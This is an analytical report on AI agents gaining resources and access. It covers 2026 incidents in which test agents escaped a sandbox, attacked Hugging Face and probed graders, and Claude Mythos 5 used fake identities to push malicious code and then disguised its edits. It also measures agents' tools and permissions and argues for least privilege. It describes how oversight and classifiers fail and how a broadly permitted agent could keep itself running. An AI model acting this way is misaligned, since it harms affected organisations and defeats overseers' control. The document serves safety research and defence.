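An agent that steals computing power no longer needs a profit to grow, so competition and identity checks matter much less. Its growth depends almost entirely on how quickly the owners of the machines notice and remove it. If every copy started one more each month and owners then removed 60% of all copies, the number would fall by a fifth each month, but if they removed only 40%, it would grow by a fifth. The hacking trend therefore seems more important here than any of the earning experiments.

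A thousand cheap copies cost about $8.8 million a year, which is the budget of a fairly small company and far less than the leading AI developers spend. Even at that scale, it would be a serious failure of control if nobody could switch them off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly argues that even fairly limited systems can be difficult to control when enough of them are running.

A reasonable standard for large-scale acquisition is that the system keeps growing while providers actively try to close its accounts, and that it controls enough money or computing power to compete with major companies. None of the tests described above demonstrates either part. They do make small-scale acquisition look plausible, since models have passed simplified versions of the early steps and an agent has brought in real revenue for at least a week. The budget suggests that where an agent falls between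 small and large scale depends mostly on its margin and how fast others shut it down. No one has measured either of these well.

Researchers could measure the margin fairly safely. They could give an agent a fixed sum and real customers, run it for several months under a company's name, and record every cost and each time a person had to step in. The rate of shutdown is much harder to measure, because a realistic test would mean releasing a system that tries to survive while people try to remove it. Uuk and colleagues suggest that for the most dangerous capabilities, responsible research may never produce evidence that fully reflects real conditions.

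## Incidents in which agents acted beyond their assigned tasks

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into real companies' computers and tried to trick real people, although nobody had told them to. Unlike the simulated workplaces, these were live systems whose owners could notice and respond. The evidence comes from case reports, which describe a few events in detail and cover only incidents that somebody noticed.

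### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

On 7 July 2026, OpenAI restarted a set of cybersecurity tests that eventually involved at least tens of thousands of agents. Each agent's task, taken from a benchmark called ExploitGym, was to break into a piece of software using one specified vulnerability and retrieve a hidden string of characters called a flag. The agent could run programs in its own isolated environment and install software packages from an internal repository. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

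METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that by 13 July about 1,200 of the agents had exchanged messages through the package repository and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in the repository's software and found login credentials exposed online. They then ran code on 41 of the worker programs that process datasets for Hugging Face, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

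Hugging Face therefore lost control of some private data and passwords, and had to shut the agents out. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. The agents had also used a customer's workspace at Modal, a cloud-computing company, as a base for the attack. Modal's chief technology officer said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the customer had left the workspace open to anyone on the internet.

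OpenAI had already tried to close this route. Agents had been leaving each other notes in the repository since May, and in late June some of them gained administrator access to it. OpenAI took it offline on 5 July and rebuilt it with tighter rules. Agents reached an outside website again within about a day of the restart.

### What the agents were looking for

Within hours of setting up their main message board, the agents found a way to calculate the flag for any task. Many didn't simply submit it, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a scorer would check their records and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended vulnerability. OpenAI hadn't set up that check, so these agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

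METR concluded that the main motive for the attack seemed to be learning how the scorer worked. It had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 in getting shared infrastructure or credentials more broadly. The main motive was the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30.

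OpenAI's account puts more weight on the search for solutions. The two motives overlap, since a record of an earlier attempt might show both the answer and how the scorer treated it. But many agents had already decided that their tasks were impossible, and they may often have been right. Of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's tests, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In terms of Carlsmith's comparison, these agents' best ordinary option was very poor.

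Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably end their own runs, so that the others could learn about the scorer. One agent with a very large budget left reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." This is consistent with the classic argument, which treats survival only as a means, because an agent that expects to fail anyway gains little by continuing to run. The argument does not explain the agent's concern for the others. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and believes the habit carried over to agents they were never meant to contact.

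One agent found email credentials and considered writing to a dataset's owner to ask for access, but it dropped the idea after it asked the other agents for permission and one objected that this would amount to manipulating a real person. Such restraint was rare. Of 533 agents that had used the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined the attack, and agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that it was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

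Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts. They took no payment, but OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its editing decisions.

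### The UK test of Claude Mythos 5

In late July, AISI was testing seven models on simulated computer networks, where each agent had to find a protected piece of data. AISI had left internet access open so agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters for dangerous cyber activity. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

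In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent files to real people and left instructions online that later agents found and used. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. But AISI says that several cases came close to causing harm, and that preventing it depended on people being vigilant.

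AISI concluded that the agent was trying to complete its assigned task. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt had led it to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the task's intended scope. The mistake doesn't fully explain the behavior, because the agent did the same in other runs where it had all the instructions it needed. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone.

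Mythos 5 might have believed that the people it contacted were part of the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this by recreating the evaluation as a simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. In a post on the same investigation, AISI (2026) reported that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person didn't lower the attack rate. Models from other companies showed similar but weaker results.

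A weakness of the replays is that the targets really were simulated, so a model that suspected this was right, even if its reasons were bad. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure. This seems sensible, because a model that accepts bad reasons for thinking its targets aren't real could also accept them outside a test.

Anthropic's separate investigation, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), found unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from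 better training or from awareness of the test.

### Other incidents involving Claude

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests built by an outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Claude may have mistaken the organisations' systems for part of the exercise, so these incidents are weaker evidence about its motives than the AISI case. The facts come from Anthropic, which notified everyone affected.

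Anthropic published a broader review in October 2026, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

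In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip ended up in spam, but *Fortune* reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The model exceeded its task but did not gain power, since a false tip gives it no obvious resources or influence.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Access the designers meant to give | What the agents gained | Would narrower access have prevented it? |
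|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | An isolated environment and a package repository | Internet access, credentials and control of other organisations' machines | Probably, without the shared repository |
| AISI's test | The internet, for downloading tools | Fake accounts and contact with real people | Probably, with access only to approved sites |
| Four Claude incidents | A simulated network | Access to real organisations' systems | Yes, if the configuration had been correct |
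| Claude on real websites | Internet access for tests and internal work | Mostly a way around a restriction | Yes, for tests that can run offline |

In all four cases, the agents could take actions that the designers hadn't intended, but only OpenAI's agents had to exploit new software flaws to do so. Mythos 5 used internet access that AISI had given it for another purpose. In the four Claude incidents, a configuration error had given the models more access than anyone intended.

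The closure calculation described earlier, which works out everything an agent's granted actions can lead to, would have caught only part of the OpenAI case. The permissions the agents needed to install packages also let them leave each other messages, so an auditor could have found that route in advance. Nobody could have written rules for the unknown flaws, but a cautious auditor could still have assumed that the repository would fail and asked what the agents could then reach.

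The agents were mostly looking for details of how one benchmark is scored, which are useless for almost anything else. But they also gained internet access, passwords and control of machines, which would help with nearly any goal and which outlasted the tasks. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to the repository. They also gained control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. According to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents that built on others' work that day changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. They were apparently still trying to pass a test, despite having much wider access.

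This is some support for instrumental convergence, because hundreds of agents with different programs to break into pursued the same credentials and access. However, about 95% of them ran the same model, they shared ideas, and they were all trying to pass the same benchmark, which is a much narrower range of goals than Bostrom had in mind.

The agents may also have gained access out of habit, without working out each time that it would be useful. OpenAI found that the main model probed forbidden infrastructure more often as training went on, and this probing sometimes earned a reward. In one training task, an agent had to make a social-media post show a particular time, but the site offered no way to set it. The agent gave itself full control of the machine and used it to change the time.

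Narrower access would probably have prevented most of these outcomes, but it matters which access is restricted. OpenAI had already blocked direct internet connections, but its agents got out through the service meant to make internet access unnecessary. It has since removed that repository from the test environment. AISI is building finer controls on internet access, which should make it much harder for an agent to contact strangers. But if those controls rely on a shared download service, AISI could face the same problem.

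Giving agents tasks they could complete might have helped as well, since impossible tasks led them to look for other routes. An easy way to report problems might also have helped. METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did. Some of them saw no way to do it.

### Rates, test conditions and motives

AISI's case comes closest to providing a rate, because AISI reported how many runs were uneventful. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its 43 runs. If the runs had been independent, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 11% to 35%, but they weren't, because later agents used what an earlier one had left online.

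OpenAI withheld the exact number of agents it launched. If there were at least 20,000, the 700 attackers made up no more than 3.5%. Anthropic first found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000, but that search missed a fourth. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. That scan covered many kinds of training and testing, so dividing four by 481 million wouldn't measure how often agents misbehave when they have internet access and a reason to use it.

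Incidents that nobody noticed are missing from all these figures. AISI discovered its case because its security team saw unusual traffic leaving a test system. OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test on 27 June but decided they didn't need to stop it. They didn't link their agents to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July, a week after it ended. AISI has since searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

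The cybersecurity tests also differed from ordinary use. They asked models to break into systems with some safeguards turned off, and the main model in the OpenAI case was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by more than 99% when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software from its coding product. These results suggest the July incident is a poor guide to how often customers' agents would do the same. It is more relevant to AI companies' internal tests, where agents may have fewer safeguards and work close to valuable systems.

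Motives are the least certain part of the evidence, because investigators had to infer them from what the agents wrote. The OpenAI transcripts were so long that METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although agents running that model had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. At least 96 of the transcripts also contained false records of tool use, which agents had produced while testing ways to fool the scorer. The false records METR found were all small and obvious, but it couldn't rule out better-hidden ones.

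The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has called on AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the causes of the most serious ones, preferably with independent researchers. Logs that included uneventful runs would help researchers estimate how often incidents occur. To find out whether an incident depended on the agent's access, researchers would need to replay it with the same model and task, removing one form of access at a time. Outsiders can't do this for the largest case, because OpenAI has deactivated the main model and restricted access to it.

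## Measurements of the tools and permissions given to deployed agents

The agents in these incidents were running tests for AI companies and a government institute. Many more agents now do ordinary work for customers, and whether they can acquire resources depends largely on the tools and permissions those customers give them. Four things could be changing independently.

| Trend | What it would look like at the bookkeeping firm |
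|---|---|
| More tools available | A developer publishes a payment tool that the firm could install |
| More permissions per agent | The firm installs it and raises the agent's limit from $200 to $2,000 |
| Less human approval | The bookkeeper stops confirming each payment |
| More agents | The firm runs ten agents on the same terms instead of one |

A tool that nobody installs doesn't change what any agent can do. Ten agents that can each spend $200 can together spend as much as one agent with a $2,000 limit, but shutting down one of the ten doesn't stop the others from spending.

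### Tools that agents could use

The best public data come from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to other software. Developers publish MCP servers, which are small programs that provide one or more tools and that anyone can install. Stein, at the UK AI Security Institute, found 177,436 tools on 19,388 public servers from November 2024 to February 2026. A language model sorted them into *perception* tools, which read data, *reasoning* tools, which analyse it, and *action* tools, which change something outside the agent. It also separated narrow tools, which work with one service, from general-purpose tools, such as tools that control a browser or run any program.

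Agents had about 36 times as many public tools to choose from in February 2026 as in January 2025, and monthly downloads rose from 80,000 to 14 million. The mix of tools also changed. In this table, the first four rows start in November 2024 and the last two in January 2025.

| Measure | Start | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Action tools' share of downloads | 27% | 65% |
| The same, for tools from registered companies | 21% | 71% |
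| General-purpose tools' share of downloads | 41% | 50% |
| General-purpose servers' share of published servers | About 21% | About 21% |
| New servers built with AI help | 6% | 62% |
| Servers that can make payments | 47 | 1,578 |

General-purpose servers stayed at about a fifth of what developers published, but users increasingly chose them, and 94% of the downloads of these servers involved action tools. This is probably Stein's most important finding for power-seeking, because a browser or code runner can replace many single-purpose tools that an owner has withheld.

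The number of servers that can make payments grew about 34-fold, roughly in step with public tools as a whole, which grew 36-fold. But Stein sees a shift towards tools that pay in cryptocurrency, which an agent can hold without a legal identity.

Software and IT work accounts for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads, while business management, finance and customer service account for 18% of tools and 5% of downloads. To estimate the stakes of each action tool, Stein matched it to an occupation and used a US government survey in which workers report how much their decisions affect other people and their employer. Most action tools matched medium-stakes jobs such as systems administration. Finance was the exception, with far more high-stakes tools than the general pattern would predict. However, the scores describe the occupation rather than the tool, and tools for high-stakes jobs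 mostly do the less risky parts of the work. For example, medical tools can process images but not authorise prescriptions.

The AI-built servers suggest that AI systems are helping to widen the choice of tools for other AI systems. Stein counted a server as AI-built if its first month of records contained any labelled trace of a coding agent, such as a co-author credit. This method misses servers where the agent's help was unlabelled, and it includes servers where the agent wrote very little.

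All the usage figures are based on downloads, which count installations rather than calls. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download data. A developer who sets up the same agent on 100 new virtual machines may download a server 100 times, while a company that keeps its own copy may not appear in the data. The tool count also excludes private tools, so it is a lower bound.

The calculation also treats each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If one person installs a browser server with 20 action tools and another installs a search server with one perception tool, action tools account for 95% of the total, even if both agents only look things up. Some of the rise from 27% to 65% could therefore come from the popularity of a few servers with many tools. The share of action tools probably did rise, since companies' own servers show the same shift, but the size of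 the increase is uncertain.

These figures also don't show how many tools a typical agent has. Downloads could rise 175-fold because 175 times as many people each installed one tool. Stein's data are strong evidence that more tools are available, but we can infer little from them about the permissions each agent has.

### Permissions that each agent holds

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) records what developers had published about 30 prominent agents by the end of 2025. Twenty support the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The five browser agents can all click, type and move between pages, while most of the 13 business platforms work through connectors to customer records and tend to have a narrower range of actions. The index lists documented limits on tools for eight agents and an isolated environment for nine. Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and ran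 no tests, so an agent without documented limits may still have some.

The later edition of *The AI Agent Index* can't show whether permissions are growing, because it excludes cautious deployments. It includes only agents that can write to a computer and make at least three tool calls on their own. Comparing it with the first edition (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) wouldn't reveal a trend either, because the two editions used different criteria.

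Trend data are available for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By default, it used to ask before running each potentially risky command, but users can write rules that give it standing permission to run certain commands. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule by June 2026, and that the share was rising by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. According to Anthropic, 5% of these rules allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice is almost the same.

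By contrast, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026), in *Scanning the Harness*, examined 2,660 agent setups that people had shared on GitHub and found that only 2.5% contained a broad grant of this kind. The share was 12.6% among setups with the relevant types of settings file. People are presumably more careful in files that strangers will read, and many keep their broad rules in personal settings that they don't publish. Kapner and colleagues also note that they measured what the files declare, not what the agents could do.

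People's stated limits are stricter than the rules in Anthropic's data. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports a survey of software practitioners in which 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, 58.9% said the same of email or other personal information, and 56.1% ruled out full administrator rights. Only 23.4% ruled out deletion. The respondents weren't the people in Anthropic's data, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone's rules contradict their stated limits. But someone who allows an agent to run any Python program also allows it to delete files and read whatever private data their account can open, unless something else blocks it. Some users may not realise this.

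An agent can also get broad permissions without anyone deciding to grant them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) points out that agents reach data through access controls that companies built for people and ordinary software. It cites one vendor's analysis in which accounts across several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions. An agent that is given such an account gets the unused 99% too, and may find uses for them.

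Many firms deliberately narrow their agents' permissions. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 deployed agents. One agent that investigates faults could write bug reports but not change the live system. Another had the same access as the person using it. However, 69% of the surveyed agents retrieved confidential data, so restricting what an agent can change may still leave it able to read a lot.

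### Human approval

Most evidence about firms suggests that people still check agents often. Pan and colleagues found that 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Of the 20 teams they interviewed, 16 used workflows with a fixed structure. But they collected the data between April and November 2025, and only 60 people answered the question about steps. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) cites a survey by the software company Dynatrace in which people verified 69% of agents' decisions and about half of large companies' agent projects were still trials.

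Attitudes may be changing faster. PYMNTS (2026) reports that 98.3% of chief product officers refused to give agents meaningful autonomy in August 2025, but only 63.3% refused in November. Differences in who answered, or in how they understood "meaningful", could explain as much of the drop as any change in policy. Campus Technology's *Agentic AI Moves from Pilot Phase to Production* (2026) describes a later survey by the consultancy Caylent, in which 98% of business leaders said they would let agents change live systems on their own under specific conditions, though these could be strict enough to leave agents very little autonomy.

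Records of what users do are more informative than surveys of what they would accept. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new Claude Code users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Part of this difference may arise because people who dislike unsupervised agents stop using Claude Code before their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a sign of active monitoring, but interruptions may partly replace refusals, since someone who approves each command can stop a bad one by refusing it.

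The same study covered almost a million tool calls that customers' agents made with Claude. About 80% appeared to have some safeguard, 73% appeared to have a person involved, and 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, where a mistake may be harder to spot. Claude made these judgements from limited context, and Anthropic couldn't see reviews that took place elsewhere.

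By mid-2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. When the agent did ask for permission, users approved 97% of requests. This doesn't prove that users were careless, because most requests are probably harmless. To test whether people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one ordinary request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Real users may refuse more often, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose.

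Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call this approval fatigue and argue that it gets worse over time, because people who rely on agents lose some of the skill and attention they need to supervise them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise concludes that approving each action separately is already becoming hard to sustain.

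Anthropic responded by replacing most of the requests. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans have used "auto mode" by default, in which a second AI system checks each tool call and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. In October, Anthropic began extending auto mode to most of its apps. The automated check blocked 89% of the commands shown to the testers. Willison accepts that the check is better than constant requests but points out that the other 11% would still go through, and worries more about attackers who hide instructions in material the agent reads.

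An agent that keeps trying is also more likely to get a dangerous command past the check. If the check had an independent 11% chance of missing each dangerous command, an agent that tried three would get at least one through about 30% of the time. After three blocks in a row, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, who may be a weaker reviewer than the check. A user who knows about the blocks would presumably review more carefully, though.

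Auto mode removes most human approval, but it also sets aside users' rules that would allow almost any command, so some agents now have fewer standing permissions than before. In one case inside Anthropic, a deployed Claude agent had to set up read-only access to billing records. It instead chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and auto mode blocked it. A broad role is often the easiest one to get working, so the case doesn't show that Claude wanted the extra control.

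### The number of agents

Usage figures from AI companies strongly suggest that more agents are in use. According to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), the share of OpenAI's active users at outside organisations who used Codex, its agent for coding and other work, rose from almost zero in August 2025 to about 17% by June 2026. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the number of individual users who aren't developers rose 137-fold from August 2025. That multiple is so large partly because the starting number was very small. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026.

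This growth can make the average rate of skipped approval misleading. Suppose 100 experienced users skip approval in 40% of their sessions, and then 300 newcomers join who skip it in 20%. The average falls to 25%, even though nobody has become more cautious and many more sessions now run without approval. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest Claude Code turns nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the typical length hardly changed. Anthropic thinks a similar effect helps explain this difference.

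Nearly all the agents in the Index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so more agents don't mean more independent decision-makers. If one of these models tended to take resources, a large share of the world's agents might too.

### Why companies widen access

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argued that systems which only give advice would lose out to systems that act. One reason is economic. An agent that needs six seconds for each of 100 steps finishes in ten minutes, but the job takes 110 minutes if a person takes a minute to approve each step. The other reason is that acting can make a system more intelligent, because it can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use its computing time. On this view, developers trying to build a better adviser will keep finding that the best way is to let it act.

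Recent products fit the economic half of this argument well. Anthropic says that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, although teams that chose to adopt it may have been faster anyway. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that automated checks were their only alternative to constant requests. So the obvious next step for a company that finds the requests too slow is to replace human approval with automated checks.

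Companies also want agents to do a wider range of work, which usually means connecting them to more systems. In Anthropic's *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026*, 57% of organisations used agents for work with several stages, but only 16% used them for processes that crossed several teams, so most still have room to expand. OpenAI's *The next era of knowledge work* describes Codex as able to coordinate a whole workflow and "chase down the necessary approvals", so the agent would be responsible for getting people's consent to its own work.

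Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted to offer an "always-on personal agent" after the success of OpenClaw, even though some users had complained that OpenClaw deleted email accounts and other data. Zhu and Cai describe Anthropic's August 2026 preview of a standard way for agents to find and operate physical devices. They conclude from a broad review that the growth in the ways agents can act is more convincing than the growth in evidence that people can authorise and check what agents do.

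### What holds access back

Security failures discourage companies from using agents. Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or reported security concerns for eight of the 30 agents. In Dynatrace's survey, 52% of respondents named security, privacy and compliance among the main obstacles to using agents, and 45% said they had difficulty deciding when an agent should need approval. AI companies have also restricted their own agents. Anthropic, for example, suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

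Liability may matter as much, because a company is generally responsible for what its software does to customers. In G2's *Bounded Autonomy*, 54% of respondents named risk and liability as their top constraint, and 77% said that on sensitive work they used AI only to assist people, with human approval. G2 published these figures as marketing advice for software companies, so they deserve less weight than Pan and colleagues' interviews, but the two sources are consistent about where firms keep people involved.

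Other companies can restrict an agent regardless of what its owner has permitted. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, didn't identify itself as an agent. This kind of pressure works only if a website can recognise agents. Seven of the 30 agents in the Index publish stable details that let websites verify them, while six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. The developer of another browser agent advertises that the agent can get past systems that block bots.

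These pressures affect the four trends unevenly. A cautious bank can refuse to connect an agent to its payment system, but others can still publish payment tools, and a less cautious firm can install them. Rules about oversight mostly concern approval. The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that having an overseer doesn't guarantee reliable oversight. If a company tried to comply by paying someone to review requests all day, and that person did no better than Anthropic's testers, they would stop about one dangerous command in seven.

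## Limiting an agent's permissions to what its task needs

Noyan argues in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that firms should limit an agent's access first and try to catch bad actions second, because a tired reviewer may approve a dangerous request. An agent can't misuse a password it doesn't have, however cleverly it reasons or hides what it is doing. The usual rule for deciding what to withhold is least privilege, which is about half a century old.

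### The original rule

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) wrote that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that limiting privileges limits the damage from an accident or error. Doing so also leaves fewer programs to check when somebody misuses a privilege.

One of their examples is an airline where a reservation clerk can make bookings, and can cancel them for passengers whose names he supplies. A boarding agent can also print the passenger lists for his own flights. The airline may not want the clerk to have those lists, because a manager should decide whether to give one to the police. This limit is useful even if the clerk is honest, since he may not know which requests to refuse.

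Several of Saltzer and Schroeder's other suggestions also suit AI agents. A program should have no access until someone grants it, and the system should check every use. Permission to read a file should be separate from permission to change it. A sensitive action can require two keys held by different people, and passwords can expire after a set date or number of uses. Saltzer and Schroeder treat their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that breaks one deserves a closer look but isn't necessarily wrong.

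### Setting permissions for one task

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* applies least privilege to agents at five levels: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool the agent picked, the details of the call (such as the recipient and amount), how much data the call returns, and how much authority the agent can pass to another agent.

Agents rarely start with only the permissions their task needs. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) observes that by default they have full access to every tool and all the data that people connect to them. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common software frameworks for building agents and found that they let a developer choose an agent's tools, but by default don't check whether each call is authorised.

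OAuth, the existing standard for sharing access to online accounts, is also too coarse. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that an OAuth permission covers a type of operation, such as starting a transfer, rather than the particular transfer the user wanted. An agent with permission to pay a $200 hotel deposit could use it to send a different amount to somebody else. The paper's alternative, PAuth, works out the specific operations that the user's request implies and authorises only those.

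A task may not have a single smallest set of permissions, a problem that *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines. For example, an agent could find the dates of a conference in the traveller's calendar or in an invitation in her mailbox. Access to either one is enough, and neither permission includes the other, so someone has to judge which would do more damage if misused.

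### Apollo Research's framework

Least privilege limits an agent's permissions for a given task, but it doesn't address whether the agent should have that task. The narrowest permissions for running a power grid still include control of the grid. Stix and colleagues therefore start with the *deployment context*, meaning what an AI system is for and where it operates. A military system that transcribes old documents is much less dangerous than one that helps select targets. They would rule out a few deployments, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

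The deployer should next ask whether the task needs each affordance, consider everything the system could do with it, and then restrict permissions to the minimum. Stix and colleagues chose these three factors because a deployer can change them now, whereas researchers still disagree about which abilities and tendencies would make an AI system uncontrollable.

They don't expect these limits to hold for ever. Their worry is a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could get by itself, enough ability and access to cause a loss of control as soon as something triggers it. Their argument has four steps:

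1. AI systems will keep getting more capable, and competition will push people to give them more access.
2. Society will therefore probably reach a state of vulnerability.
3. The trigger could be misalignment, where a system's goals differ from what people intended, or a malfunction that has nothing to do with its goals. Nobody can guarantee that neither will ever happen.
4. So a loss of control will probably occur eventually, unless safeguards hold it off indefinitely.

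The data on deployed agents give the first step some support. The fourth step depends on how the risk changes over time. A constant 1% risk each year adds up to 63% over a century, but if better safeguards halved the risk every year, the total would stay below 2%. Stix and colleagues are right that nobody could prove in advance that the risk is zero, but that doesn't show that disaster is likely. A lasting loss of control would probably take a long series of correct actions, which a random malfunction seems less likely to produce than a wrong goal.

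Because the definition includes access that a system could get by itself, giving an agent few permissions keeps a firm out of the state of vulnerability only if the agent's effective action space is also small.

### A travel-booking agent

Suppose the bookkeeping firm uses an agent to book staff travel. An employee asks it to arrange a flight to Lisbon and three nights there for at most $1,500. The firm could set up the agent in one of two ways.

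| | Broad version | Narrow version |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Read and send from the employee's account | None; updates reach her through a fixed form |
| Calendar | Read and change | Read the dates of this trip |
| Web | Browser with her saved logins | Search and booking tools for approved travel sellers |
| Money | Company card with a $20,000 limit | Card number that works only at those sellers, up to $1,500 |
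| Code | Run any program | None |
| Duration | Until someone cancels it | 48 hours |
| Non-refundable payments | No approval | The employee approves each one |

If the agent's real goal were to keep itself running, the broad version could rent a server, install a program there and pay with the card. At $730 a month, $20,000 would run one copy of the cheap model described earlier for about 27 months. The mailbox may be even more useful than the card, because many services send password-reset links by email. An agent that can read those links could take over the employee's other accounts and then delete the warnings.

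The narrow version's $1,500 would pay for two months of the same model, but no approved seller rents servers, so the restriction on who can receive the money matters more than the amount. The approved sellers also need checking, because if one of them offered gift cards, the agent could use the travel budget to buy something closer to cash.

The narrow agent could still do some harm. It could waste the budget, reveal where the employee will be, or use the special requests box to write to hotel staff. It could also favour one seller. If it chose a hotel that cost $50 too much on each of 200 trips, the firm would lose $10,000 a year without any single booking looking wrong. Limits on each trip can't prevent this, so someone would have to compare bookings over time to detect it.

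The software that takes the payment should enforce the rule that the user must approve a purchase, so that the rule doesn't depend on the model following it. Stix and colleagues describe a case in which a user told OpenAI's Operator agent only to find the cheapest option, and it bought the item without asking. OpenAI had trained Operator to ask before irreversible actions such as purchases. If the payment tool had required the user's confirmation, the purchase wouldn't have gone through when the model failed to ask.

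The narrow version also fails to complete some legitimate bookings.

| Booking | Why it fails | Possible fix |
|---|---|---|
| A small hotel that takes bookings only by email | No email access | Let the agent write to that one address |
| The last available trip, at $1,600 | Over the limit | Raise the limit by $100 for this trip |
| A non-refundable fare that expires while the employee is asleep | Nobody can approve it | Approve fares below $400 in advance |
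| A new flight after the airline cancels the first | Access has expired | Renew access for the days of travel |
| A visa that requires a scan of her passport | No access to her files | She uploads the scan herself |

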